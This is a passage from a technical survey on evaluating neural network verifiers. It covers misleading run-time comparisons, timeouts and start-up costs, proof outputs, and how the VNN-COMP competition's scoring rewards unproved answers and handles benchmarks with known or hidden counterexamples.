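provided that V is larger than L. If it isn't, no number of questions will repay the cost of the set.

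In the example network, each value of c is a separate question about the same hidden pair (h1, h2). Suppose that each cut takes one second and that checking a value of c against the three corners of the triangle takes 0.1 seconds. Computing the set takes three cuts, one at h1 and then one at h2 in each half, so S = 3. At c = 2.5 the verifier needs two cuts, so V is about 2 and the break-even point is 3/(2 − 0.1), or about 1.6 questions. The verifier is therefore faster for one such question, taking 2 seconds compared with 3.1, but computing the set is faster for two, taking 3.2 seconds compared with 4.

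At c = 3.5 the verifier needs one bound and no cuts. If the bound also takes 0.1 seconds, V equals L and the time spent on the set is never recovered. The break-even point therefore depends on how hard the questions are as well as on the network.

ACAS Xu properties 1 and 2 cover the same input region, so Yang and colleagues (2020) could use the same output sets for both. The times below are totals over all 45 networks, in seconds.

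| Method | Property 1 | Property 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face lattice | 31,312 (including building the sets) | 255 | 31,567 |
| ReluVal | 467 | 28,019 | 28,486 |

On property 2 alone, the face-lattice method looks more than a hundred times faster, but only because the time to build the sets is in the other column. ReluVal is still slightly ahead over both properties. If later questions took it as long as these two did on average, the break-even point would be

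31,312 / (14,243 − 255) ≈ 2.2,

and the sets would be cheaper from the third question on.

This estimate depends heavily on ReluVal's three very long runs. Without those three networks, the same calculation gives about 127 questions. On 33 of the 45 networks, deciding property 2 from scratch with ReluVal took less time than checking the stored sets, so V is smaller than L for those questions. One network's set has almost 1.3 million pieces, and checking them took 19.5 seconds, while ReluVal found a counterexample in 0.04 seconds.

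A stored output set can be used only for questions about the same network and the inputs it covers. Properties 3 and 4 concern other input regions, so they required new sets. In robustness testing, every image has its own perturbation set, so there are few questions to check against each output set. A digit classifier, for example, has only nine rival classes per image. Reuse makes more sense when many questions concern one region, as in control. Yang and colleagues (2020) propose dividing a wide input range into small regions and storing their output sets in a library, so that later questions about any part of the range can be answered by lookup.

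### Tightness settings

Many set-returning methods have a setting that trades accuracy for speed, so one method can have very different run times on the same problem. Yang and colleagues (2021) measured this with their inner-set method on the one-pixel problem described earlier. The setting is a relaxation factor, the share of units at which the method follows both halves of a cut, and the result is exact when it is 1.0.

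| Relaxation factor | ε = 0.02: time (s) | ε = 0.02: sets | ε = 0.10: time (s) | ε = 0.10: sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.3 | 124 | 5.2 | 143 |
| 0.2 | 8.6 | 1,602 | 24.2 | 11,445 |
| 0.4 | 12.5 | 4,109 | 66.4 | 44,986 |
| 0.6 | 23.7 | 14,274 | 268.3 | 223,970 |
| 0.8 | 32.3 | 22,449 | 968.7 | 835,045 |
| 1.0 | 48.7 | 42,931 | 2,930.1 | 2,722,864 |

At ε = 0.10, going from the loosest setting to the exact one increases the run time by a factor of more than 500 and the number of sets by a factor of 19,000. At the loosest setting, the run takes about five seconds for either ε, so that time is a poor measure of the problem's difficulty. Each additional set adds roughly a millisecond to these five seconds.

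According to Yang and colleagues (2021), even the sparse sets at the loosest setting approximate the outline of the exact set well. Five seconds may be the relevant time for someone who wants a picture of the outputs or a quick search for misclassifications, but only the last row's time is relevant for a proof, because the other rows give times for inner sets.

Methods that compute outer sets have similar settings. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) encloses the outputs of networks with smooth activation functions by bounding how far they extend in several chosen directions. The method keeps splitting the input region until the upper and lower bounds on each distance are within a chosen tolerance of each other. For a neural network that steers a simulated quadrotor, tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the run time from 375 to 662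 seconds and the number of parts in the split region from 0.93 million to 1.7 million.

In another of their tests, on a small network with three hidden layers, their method took 47.5 seconds and a plain zonotope method took 0.003. A table of run times would put their method far behind, although it returned a much tighter set. When they compared it with the verifier ReachMM, they therefore adjusted both tools to take about one second and compared the sizes of the resulting sets. They also ran both tools with many combinations of settings and plotted set size against run time. Such a plot is more informative than a single run time because it shows which tool returns the smaller set in a given time.

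A larger outer set can sometimes prove more than a smaller one, so size is an imperfect measure of usefulness. A user who wants only a verdict gains nothing from further tightening once the sign of the margin is clear.

### What to do with timeouts

When a tool runs out of time on a problem, nobody knows how long it would have needed. Someone who averages run times can leave that problem out or count the time limit as the solving time, but either choice can reverse a ranking.

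Suppose two tools attempt ten problems, eight easy and two hard. Tool A solves each easy problem in 5 seconds and never solves the hard ones. Tool B takes 10 seconds on each easy problem and 60 seconds on each hard one.

| Treatment of A's two timeouts | Average for A (s) | Average for B (s) | Apparently faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 5 | 20 | A |
| Enter a limit of 70 seconds | 18 | 20 | A |
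| Enter a limit of 100 seconds | 24 | 20 | B |
| Enter a limit of 300 seconds | 64 | 20 | B |

Leaving out the timeouts favours A because its average then covers only easy problems, while B's includes the hard ones. Counting each timeout as the time limit makes the result depend on a number that has nothing to do with either tool. It is more informative to report that A is twice as fast on the eight problems both solved, and that B solves two more, than to report any of the averages.

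The 2020 ACAS Xu results include timeouts in one total and leave them out of another. On property 1, NNV solved 14 networks and reached the five-hour limit on the other 31. Yang and colleagues (2020) give its total as more than 711,271 seconds, of which 558,000 come from the timeouts. For property 2, they give a total of more than 370 seconds, which covers only the time NNV spent checking the 14 sets it had managed to compute and omits the same 31 networks. The summary table lists the 370 seconds in the same column as ReluVal's 28,019 seconds for all 45 networks. The "more than" sign and the count of timeouts show that NNV's total is incomplete, but a ranking by time alone would put NNV far ahead of ReluVal.

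Recording the time limit as the run time of an unfinished run can also hide how much faster one tool is than another. Based on the totals for property 1, the face-lattice method was 23 times faster than NNV, but on the 14 networks that both completed, it was 51 times faster. The totals count each of NNV's 31 unfinished runs as five hours, though each would have taken longer.

NNV finished every network whose output set has up to 154,449 pieces and none with 181,291 or more, so an average over its completed runs would cover only the simpler networks.

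The time limit affects the ranking even when a study counts solved problems instead of averaging times. Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *PEREGRINN*, compared five complete verifiers on 300 robustness problems, using three digit classifiers, 50 images and two values of ε. With very short limits, a verifier called Neurify solved by far the most problems. With a limit of 300 seconds, it came fourth:

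| Verifier | Solved within 300 s | How much faster PEREGRiNN was on average |
|---|---|---|
| PEREGRiNN | 206 | – |
| nnenum | 172 | 1.25 times |
| Venus | 159 | 1.35 times |
| Neurify | 149 | 1.4 times |
| Marabou | 125 | 1.85 times |

The averages give a poor idea of how the tools behave on individual problems. For one image, Neurify needed 0.01 seconds and PEREGRiNN needed 0.14. For another image on the same network, PEREGRiNN needed 24.66 seconds and Neurify had no answer after 600. Neither difference is close to the factor of 1.4 between their averages. The averages probably count each unsolved problem as taking the full time limit, since the factors between them roughly match the ratios of unsolved problems. Marabou, for example, left 175 problems unsolved and PEREGRiNN left 94, a ratio of 1.86.

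A method that fails quickly can also distort a table of run times. When Yang and colleagues (2021) tested other tools on single-pixel changes to colour images, some outer-set methods were faster than the exact method but failed to verify most of the images. On those images, their run times measure how long they took to return "unknown".

### Start-up time, hardware and settings

Before a tool can start on a problem, it has to load its software, read the network and perhaps prepare a graphics processor. Ladner and colleagues measured this start-up time by running each tool on trivial networks and taking its shortest time. The results range from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT. The competition's problem-by-problem times appear to exclude start-up. For example, α,β-CROWN's time on problem 48 is 0.32 seconds, although it takes 5.6 seconds to start. Adding the start-up time back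 changes the order of the tools.

| Tool | Start-up (s) | Problem 48 without start-up (s) | Problem 48 with start-up (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 0.9 | 0.27 | 1.2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 5.6 | 0.32 | 5.9 |
| NeuralSAT | 3.2 | 0.50 | 3.7 |
| CORA | 1.0 | 2.05 | 3.1 |
| NNV | 8.2 | 7.30 | 15.5 |

α,β-CROWN is six times faster than CORA when start-up time is excluded, but CORA is almost twice as fast when it is included. The right comparison depends on the user. A program that checks thousands of images in one session starts the verifier only once, so the times without start-up are the relevant ones. Someone who runs a single check from the command line has to wait for the full time.

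Subtracting the start-up time doesn't remove every fixed delay. NeuralSAT took at least 11.1 seconds on every UNSAT problem in the ACAS Xu benchmark, but less than a fifth of a second on most of the SAT ones. A likely explanation is its initial attack, which runs to its limit when no counterexample exists. If so, a shorter attack would make NeuralSAT look much faster on UNSAT problems, even though its proof method hadn't changed.

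Fixed overhead matters most on tiny networks. Sharifi and Fazlyab ran several bounding methods inside the same branching program on a controller with 20 hidden units. Their own method took 0.04 seconds, and CROWN, a widely used form of linear bound propagation, took 3.3 seconds. CROWN was slower even though it reached the tolerance with only one part, compared with an average of 3.5 for their method. Bounding a 20-unit network once requires very little arithmetic, so most of the 3.3 seconds is probably software overhead. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method would be faster on a large network.

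Hardware affects tools differently too. The competition lets each team choose among cloud machines of equal cost. nnenum ran on 64 virtual processors with no GPU, while NNV ran on 32 with a GPU that its star-set methods don't use. Equal cost is a reasonable rule for users who rent machines, but here it gave those methods half as many processors as nnenum. Khedr and colleagues instead gave every tool a single processor core, which is simple but removes the advantage of tools designed to run in parallel.

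Default settings can put a tool at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues (2020) used them for ReluVal and for Marabou's divide-and-conquer mode. They noted that the best values differ between networks, so both tools may have performed below their best. In the PEREGRiNN comparison, Khedr and colleagues set five options for Venus but left Marabou and Neurify on their defaults, apart from limiting them to one thread.

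They also switched off nnenum's adversarial search, which looks for counterexamples before the main computation, but PEREGRiNN kept its initial search, which runs the network on random permitted inputs and stops if one is a counterexample. Switching off nnenum's search would be sensible in a test of proof methods alone. Here, on images that are not robust, PEREGRiNN could finish after a lucky sample, while nnenum had to find a counterexample through its set computation. The results don't show how much this matters, because the study has no run of nnenum with the search switched on.

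### Pricing extra output inside one tool

The most direct way to measure how much time an extra output adds is to run one tool twice on the same problem, once with the output and once without it. Hardware, programming language, start-up and most settings are then the same in both runs, so the difference in run time comes from the output.

We can count cuts in the example network. One version of the program stops as soon as it has a verdict, and the other continues until it has the whole output set.

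| c | Cuts for the verdict | Cuts for the whole set | Extra cuts for the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0, if an attack finds (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Computing the set takes the least extra time at c = 2.5, the hardest of the three questions, because the verifier has already done most of the cutting to reach its verdict. Sets will therefore look slower to compute on a benchmark full of easy problems than on one with many difficult problems. The extra time should be measured for each problem, not as one factor for the tool.

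The run-time difference also depends on what the version without the output may do. If it uses the same exact method and only stops earlier, the difference is the time spent finishing the set. If it may also use coarse outer sets, as NNV does in the competition, the difference is how much longer computing an exact set takes than the tool's quickest way to reach a verdict. This second difference is usually larger.

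Existing results include some run times of this kind, such as the millisecond for each further set in the relaxation-factor experiment. In the ACAS Xu results, the face-lattice method took only 0.8 per cent as long to check property 2 against the stored sets as it took to build those sets and check property 1, so almost all of its time is spent computing the sets.

Comparing only run times also leaves out memory use. Yang and colleagues (2021) ran NNV's exact mode on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, and it completed the tests only at the smallest of four values of ε. At the three larger values, it ran out of memory.

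The experiments that Khedr and colleagues ran on PEREGRiNN are a good model for the method, although they tested components instead of outputs. They replaced one component at a time, kept the rest of the program unchanged, and measured both run time and the number of calls to the linear-programming solver, which depends much less on the machine than run time does. A developer comparing outputs could similarly count the parts or pieces that each version of the program processes.

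### The cost of a checkable proof

A verdict of "not robust" normally comes with a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once, but a verdict of "robust" usually comes with no evidence, so the user has to trust the verifier. A checkable proof would remove the need for this trust. It is another output whose effect on run time can be measured by running a tool with and without it.

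For a branch-and-bound verifier, the proof can be a record of the parts and the reason why each one is safe. In the example network at c = 2.5, the verifier finished three parts:

- With h1 off, the relaxation gives h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/2. Adding half of x1 ≤ 1 and half of −x2 ≤ 1 gives h2 ≤ 2.
- With both units on, h1 + h2 = 2·x1, and twice x1 ≤ 1 gives a total of at most 2.
- With h1 on and h2 off, h1 + h2 = x1 + x2, and adding x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 gives the same limit.

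Each reason is a list of multipliers for known inequalities. Without searching or optimising, a separate program can add up the inequalities, confirm that the result is below 2.5, and check that the three parts cover every case. Finding the multipliers is the hard part, but the verifier's bounding method has often found them already.

The extra work comes from saving the multipliers for every part, and a hard problem may have millions of parts. A GPU verifier that processes parts in large batches would have to copy the multipliers out of the GPU's memory. Rounding adds more work, because multipliers in ordinary computer arithmetic may not prove exactly the bound that the verifier reported. The checker's own run time is separate and also grows with the number of parts.

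Ladner and colleagues note that research on proof generation is growing, and they list requiring proofs for UNSAT answers as a longer-term goal for the competition. The 2026 rules don't require proofs, so the 2026 run times of tools that ran without producing them don't include the time this would take. If a later competition requires proofs, a tool may appear slower than in 2026 even though its search for a verdict has become faster.

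### When the user needs only a verdict

Extra output doesn't matter to someone who needs only a verdict, so that person is right to compare the time each tool takes to reach one, as in the comparison of RsO with DeepZono. For property 1, ReluVal's total of 467 seconds is much better than the slower method's 31,312, and it would be strange to credit the slower method for sets that nobody will look at.

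The objection is correct about the choice of tool. But the comparison still has to measure each tool's time to a verdict, and the 31,312 seconds don't quite do that. Yang and colleagues (2020) computed all the output sets before checking the property. One of their two algorithms processes groups of pieces separately all the way to the output, so a modified version could check each group as it arrives and stop at the first violation.

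Letting the exact method stop at the first counterexample would save nothing on property 1, because all 45 networks satisfy the property and the method has to go through every piece. On property 2, 39 networks have a counterexample, and a version that stopped early might have needed only a fraction of the pieces. A user who wanted only the verdict on property 2 and didn't already have the sets from property 1 would need that version's run time, which the published results don't include.

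## How the yearly verification competition scores tools

Developers have tested their verifiers against each other every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The organisers run every tool on the same problems and award points for correct verdicts. Since 2023 they have awarded no points for speed, so a verdict just before the time limit counts as much as one that takes a second. These rules remove many of the problems with run-time tables. But the organisers often can't check a "robust" answer, so it can earn points even if the tool hasn't proved it.

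### The rules in 2026

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and related instances form a benchmark. The regular track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. Ladner and colleagues give the points for each answer:

- A correct UNSAT answer (the property holds) earns 10 points.
- A SAT answer with a valid counterexample earns 10 points.
- A wrong answer loses 150 points.
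- A timeout, a crash or "unknown" earns nothing.

If tools disagree, the one that reported SAT has to provide a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on that input to check it.

On each benchmark, the tool with the most points gets a score of 100 and the others get proportionally less. A tool with negative points gets 0. A tool's final score is the sum of its benchmark scores, and the maximum in 2026 was 2,400. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344.0, followed by vibecheck with 2,278.6 and PyRAT with 1,813.6.

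Every benchmark has the same weight, so a single answer counts for more in a benchmark with fewer instances. The cersyve benchmark, about safety certificates for controllers, has 12 instances, and each correct answer adds 8.3 to the final score. The safenlp benchmark, about classifying sentences, has 1,080, and each adds 0.09. Wrong answers also matter more in a small benchmark. On cersyve, nnenum found three counterexamples but gave one wrong answer, which reduced its score to 0. On safenlp, it gave 54 wrong answers and still scored 2.9.

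The final score also depends on how many benchmarks a tool can handle. nnenum solved every instance of two benchmarks but came eleventh of 13, partly because it entered only about half of the benchmarks. In *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the scoring favours tools that support every benchmark. They consider this a useful incentive but say it might put off new teams.

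In the first competition, teams used their own computers, with 4 to 40 processors, so nobody could compare the results. Teams now choose from cloud machines of equal cost, most of which were about three dollars an hour in 2022. They may also tune their tools for each benchmark. The scores therefore show how well a tool performs when its developers set it up, and a new user may not do as well.

The competition awards no points for an output set. NNV can construct the set of all counterexamples, but it would earn the same 10 points for just one. A tool that returns sets therefore scores best if it stops as soon as it has a verdict. RPM, a Stanford University tool that entered in 2021, was built to do this. It computes an exact reachable set piece by piece and can stop at the first unsafe input. NNV's fifth place in 2026 reflects how many verdicts it reached within the time limits, not the quality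 of its sets.

### The time bonus

The competition at first awarded points for speed. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes a bonus of 2 points for the fastest tool on each solved instance and 1 point for the second fastest. Any time below one second counted as one second, and times within 0.2 seconds of each other counted as equal. On one ACAS Xu instance, nnenum took 6.4 seconds and got 12 points, while α,β-CROWN took 64.8 seconds, about ten times as long, and got 10.

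The bonus mattered more for easy counterexamples. If random tests or a simple attack could find a counterexample, the instance was worth 1 point instead of 10, so the fastest tool got 3 points and most of the others got 1.

Start-up time also complicated the scoring. The organisers subtracted it from each run time, but ERAN, the verifier from ETH Zurich, started faster in CPU mode than in GPU mode. With one start-up time per tool, ERAN scored 581.1, just behind the University of Oxford's OVAL with 582.0. With a separate start-up time for each mode, ERAN scored 643.4, well ahead of OVAL. The organisers gave both tools third place.

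| Year | Proof | Counterexample | Wrong answer | Time bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 | 10, or 1 if easy to find | −100 | yes |
| 2022 | 10 | 10 | −100 | yes |
| 2023–2026 | 10 | 10 | −150 | no |

The competition dropped the time bonus in 2023 and raised the penalty for a wrong answer. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, note that this competition, unlike earlier ones, awarded no time bonus. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) and the 2025 report repeat this remark, which can make the change seem more recent than it was.

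Run time still affects scores through the time limits, which the person proposing a benchmark chooses. ACAS Xu allows 116 seconds per instance, so NNV earned as many points for solving one instance in 38 seconds as α,β-CROWN did for solving it in 2.26. The team behind CORA set a short limit for its own benchmark, cora_2024, to encourage fast verification. It allows 1.5 hours for 180 instances, or 30 seconds each. A tool that needs 40 seconds per instance would get full points on ACAS Xu but none on cora_2024.

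### A baseline that starts with PGD

Kaulen entered SuperSimple, the minimal baseline that starts with PGD, partly to find out which benchmarks had become too easy. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. The table shows both tools' results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Counterexamples: SuperSimple | Counterexamples: α,β-CROWN | Proofs: SuperSimple | Proofs: α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple's score |
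|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| malbeware | 29 | 29 | 120 | 121 | 99.3 |
| cora_2024 | 126 | 127 | 21 | 25 | 96.7 |
| safenlp | 662 | 662 | 161 | 418 | 76.2 |
| ACAS Xu | 38 | 47 | 54 | 139 | 49.5 |
| ml4acopf | 0 | 6 | 17 | 62 | 25.0 |
| cifar100 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 127 | 20.6 |

The attack SuperSimple found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN. About two thirds of SuperSimple's counterexamples come from safenlp. The difference between the two tools is 175 counterexamples, of which 95 come from six benchmarks where SuperSimple has no recorded results. Another 61 come from SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, which were designed to test verifiers. On all the other benchmarks together, α,β-CROWN found 992 counterexamples, about 2 per cent more than SuperSimple's 973.

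PGD may still miss many counterexamples, because if every tool starts with a similar attack, they may all miss the same ones. The choice of instances also affects the result. The proposers of ml4acopf, a benchmark about power grids, adjusted its problems until a simple PGD attack failed on them, and SuperSimple found none of the six counterexamples there. For cifar100, the proposers removed every image that plain bound propagation could verify, and SuperSimple proved none of the rest.

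On cora_2024, the leaders solved 152 instances, 127 of them by finding counterexamples. PGD alone would have scored 82.9 without proving anything. The benchmark is supposed to test fast verification, but most of the available points are for successful attacks.

The 2021 rule for easy counterexamples would have changed this. If each counterexample SuperSimple found had been worth 1 point instead of 10, PGD alone would have scored 32.6 on cora_2024 and 13.7 on safenlp, compared with 61.3 on safenlp under the actual rules. SuperSimple's full score on safenlp would have dropped from 76.2 to 46.9, because the remaining points would have depended mostly on proofs.

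In 2021, DNNF, from the University of Virginia, entered with only an attack, PGD, and scored 24.3 out of a possible 800, or 3 per cent. Without SAT ReLU, SuperSimple's counterexamples alone would have scored about 336 out of 2,400, or 14 per cent. The change in the rules explains only part of this difference, because the benchmarks also changed.

### Points for unproved answers

Because UNSAT answers come without a proof, the organisers can mark one as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. If no tool does, the answer earns 10 points.

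Let q be the probability that an UNSAT answer is wrong and that another tool exposes it. The expected number of points is

10(1 − q) − 150q = 10 − 160q,

which is positive whenever q is below 1/16. A tool that wants to maximise its points should therefore report UNSAT whenever it is reasonably confident, even without a proof. With the earlier penalty of 100 points, the threshold was 1/11.

SobolBox, for example, bases its UNSAT answers on a sampled range of outputs. Its developer calls these answers unsound, but SobolBox earned most of its points from them on several benchmarks. The last column of the table shows what SobolBox would have scored if it had answered "unknown" instead of UNSAT.

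| Benchmark | Accepted UNSAT answers | Wrong answers | Actual score | Score without UNSAT answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 115 | 0 | 84.4 | 22.6 |
| linearizenn | 59 | 0 | 100.0 | 1.7 |
| tllverifybench | 20 | 0 | 100.0 | 37.5 |
| collins_rul_cnn | 1 | 0 | 29.0 | 27.4 |
| cgan | 9 | 2 | 0 | 50.0 |

The last row assumes that both wrong answers on cgan were UNSAT. Over all benchmarks, SobolBox scored 450.8, and without its UNSAT answers it would have scored about 277.

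All 115 UNSAT answers on ACAS Xu were correct, which we know because three other tools solved all 186 instances. A moderate number of samples also covers the inputs well, since ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, linearizenn four and tllverifybench two. But a user with a new network would have no proof from another tool to confirm the answer. On cgan, SobolBox received credit for nine UNSAT answers, one more than either of the two leaders could prove. The extra answer was probably for the one instance that neither leader solved, and it may well be correct, but nobody has proved it.

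Setting negative scores to 0 also helps tools that guess. A program that printed "UNSAT" for every instance without analyzing the network would score 100 on each of the four benchmarks where no tool found a counterexample: nn4sys, vggnet16, vit and yolo. It would score 73.3 on linearizenn, where only one of the 60 instances has a known counterexample, and 4 on metaroom. Its scores on the other 18 benchmarks would be far below zero but would count as 0. By this calculation, its total would be about 477, ahead of SobolBox and just behind nnenum, which scored 489.3.

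A tool can receive many penalties even if its proofs are sound, because Ladner and colleagues also count invalid or missing counterexamples as wrong answers. Agate, a new tool by David Shriver, received 955 penalties and a final score of 0. Shriver partly blames a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. Such a bug is much less dangerous than a false UNSAT answer, because a user who checked the counterexamples would notice it at once, whereas an UNSAT answer gives the user nothing to check.

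### Two hundred UNSAT answers

The vit benchmark contains 200 robustness problems for two small vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, returned UNSAT for all 200. α,β-CROWN came next with 123, followed by vibecheck with 111 and PyRAT with 70. ACT therefore scored 100 on this benchmark, and α,β-CROWN scored 61.5.

Nobody found a counterexample for any of the 200 instances, so ACT's answers may all be correct. But the benchmark's proposers warn that it may fail to reveal unsound verifiers, because they filtered out the images that a long PGD attack could break.

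In 2023, Marabou verified every instance of the same benchmark, but the team behind α,β-CROWN later discovered that Marabou's method was unsound. Brix and colleagues explain that Marabou passed part of the problem to the commercial solver Gurobi, which could report that no solution existed when there should have been a counterexample. Marabou finished second that year. Its error is a reason to check ACT's answers independently, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

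Scores are relative to the best tool, so ACT's result affects the other tools' scores. Without ACT, α,β-CROWN would have scored 100 on vit, and vibecheck would have scored 90.2 instead of 55.5. The overall order of the other tools would have stayed the same, and ACT would still have come tenth with a 0 on this benchmark, but in a closer competition one unchecked set of answers could decide the ranking.

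### A benchmark with known answers

One remedy is to build problems whose answers are known in advance. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester did this with SAT ReLU, which turns logical formulas into networks. A formula consists of clauses such as "x1 or not x2 or x3", where each variable is either true (1) or false (0). It is satisfiable if some choice of values makes every clause true. Manino generated 50 satisfiable formulas and 50 unsatisfiable ones, with up to 100 variables each.

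Ladner and colleagues describe the networks only in outline, but an encoding of the right size is easy to construct. The example clause fails only when x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0. For inputs of 0 or 1, the unit

ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3)

outputs 1 in this case and 0 in every other. Let the first output, y1, be 1 minus the sum of such units over all clauses. Then y1 equals 1 if every clause holds, and is smaller otherwise.

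A verifier also considers inputs between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in the formula. The expression

ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½)

is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Let y2 be the sum of this expression over all variables. An input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 then exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. With v variables and c clauses, this takes c + 2v hidden units, the same number as in the benchmark.

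Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and vibecheck, solved all 100 instances. NNV and its Python successor n2v found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the 50 UNSAT cases, and each scored 50. SuperSimple found 34 counterexamples and 31 proofs but also gave 14 wrong answers, its only ones in the competition. The 2,100-point penalty for these reduced its score on the benchmark from 65 to 0.

The competition results don't show what went wrong, but rounding is one possibility. In the encoding above, a satisfying input gives y1 = 1 and y2 = 0, so its outputs lie exactly on both limits. A tiny rounding error could make a tool rule out a real solution, or make the organisers reject a counterexample that is correct in exact arithmetic.

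### Counterexamples hidden from PGD

SAT ReLU uses artificial networks that don't resemble image classifiers, and many tools can find all its counterexamples. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers on ordinary robustness problems. If a verifier's initial attack finds a counterexample, the proof method never runs, and any bug in it goes unnoticed. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained the benchmark's networks to have counterexamples that attacks are unlikely to find.

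They first choose the counterexamples. For half of the inputs, they pick a random point in the perturbation set, some distance from the original input, and assign it a wrong class. The other inputs have no planted counterexample, so a developer can't assume that every instance should fail. They then train the network toward two conflicting goals, misclassifying the planted points and correctly classifying almost everything around them.

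The usual cross-entropy loss works badly for the planted points because it keeps increasing the lead of the wrong class, and a large lead makes the point easier for an attack to find. Zhou and colleagues instead use a loss that drops to zero once the wrong class leads by a chosen amount λ, so the point is a real counterexample but the wrong class leads by only a small margin.

For all other points, they use adversarial training, which attacks the network at each stage and trains it to resist the inputs found. Because training against only the newest attack often undid progress against earlier ones, they keep a sliding window of recent attacks for each input and train on several at once. After training, they run a stronger attack and discard every instance where it succeeds. They also discard any planted point that the network still classifies correctly.

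The resulting benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. A verifier that reports an instance with a hidden counterexample as robust is certainly wrong, even if no other tool can find the counterexample. Zhou and colleagues used the benchmark to find bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

The 2026 competition included a new version with two networks and 60 instances. All the tools with recorded results are in the table.

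| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 100.0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 83.0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39.6 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 26.4 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 26.4 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

SuperSimple's PGD attack had found almost as many counterexamples as the winner on ordinary benchmarks, but it found none here. A report of accuracy under this attack would have listed all 60 instances as unbroken, although at least 45 have a counterexample.

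Some forms of PGD may be able to find these counterexamples. n2v found 14 of them, and PGD is the only attack its developers mention, though its set computations could also have contributed. A longer attack, or one with different settings, might therefore find more than SuperSimple's did.

α,β-CROWN solved the most instances but came second because of one wrong answer. Without it, the tool would have had 590 points to vibecheck's 530. NeuralSAT's eight wrong answers cost it the whole benchmark. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed SoundnessBench, so it was not necessarily a blind test for that tool. But vibecheck comes from a different group and found 39 counterexamples, so outsiders could also find most of them.

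The scoring did not make full use of the known answers. Ladner and colleagues mention the idea of using them as the ground truth, but only for future competitions. Under the 2026 rules, a tool loses points for a false UNSAT answer only if some tool in the competition finds a counterexample. This worked on SoundnessBench because α,β-CROWN and vibecheck found so many counterexamples. If no tool had been able to find the counterexample for an instance, every tool that wrongly reported UNSAT would have earned 10 points.

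### Numerical tolerance

Even a submitted counterexample can be hard to judge. In 2025, the organisers found that the same input could give slightly different outputs on different hardware because of rounding. An input could therefore violate the property on the machine where a tool found it but not on the one the organisers used to check it.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) scored the results twice in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. For the official ranking, they accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property in their test environment with no tolerance. For an alternative ranking, they allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

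| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | Score, no tolerance | Score, tolerance 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 987.2 | 954.6 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 796.4 | 697.3 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 740.3 | 740.8 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 593.3 | 529.0 |

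The tolerance changed the scores only by letting more counterexamples refute UNSAT answers. No tool received credit for more counterexamples than before. The number of wrong answers from SobolBox rose from 55 to 437 because it lost credit for 382 UNSAT answers, about a third of those it had received credit for. NNV and nnenum swapped places.

α,β-CROWN gained 33.1 points even though its own answers were the same in both rankings. The only possible reason is that some other tool had more points on at least one benchmark and lost them when the tolerance applied. SobolBox is the most likely candidate because it lost by far the most answers. If so, unproved UNSAT answers had lowered the winner's score in the official ranking.

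But a tolerance can also make a correct proof look wrong. The example network from earlier is robust exactly when c is above 2. If c = 2.0000005, the smallest margin is 0.0000005, so the network is robust. But at the input (1, 0), class B trails by less than a millionth, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would accept this input as a counterexample. A verifier that had proved robustness would then lose 150 points. Some of SobolBox's 382 additional errors may be of this kind, but the two rankings don't show which are real mistakes.

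A tolerance on the inputs causes the same problem by enlarging the perturbation set. If x1 may be as large as 1.000001, then h1 + h2 can reach 2.000002, which is above c. The network does change class there, but at an input outside the original perturbation set.

Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the stated limits. The organisers then run the network on that input, using a fixed software version on an ordinary processor. The counterexample earns 10 points if the output violates the property within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, but it can refute other tools' UNSAT answers only if the violation holds without the tolerance.

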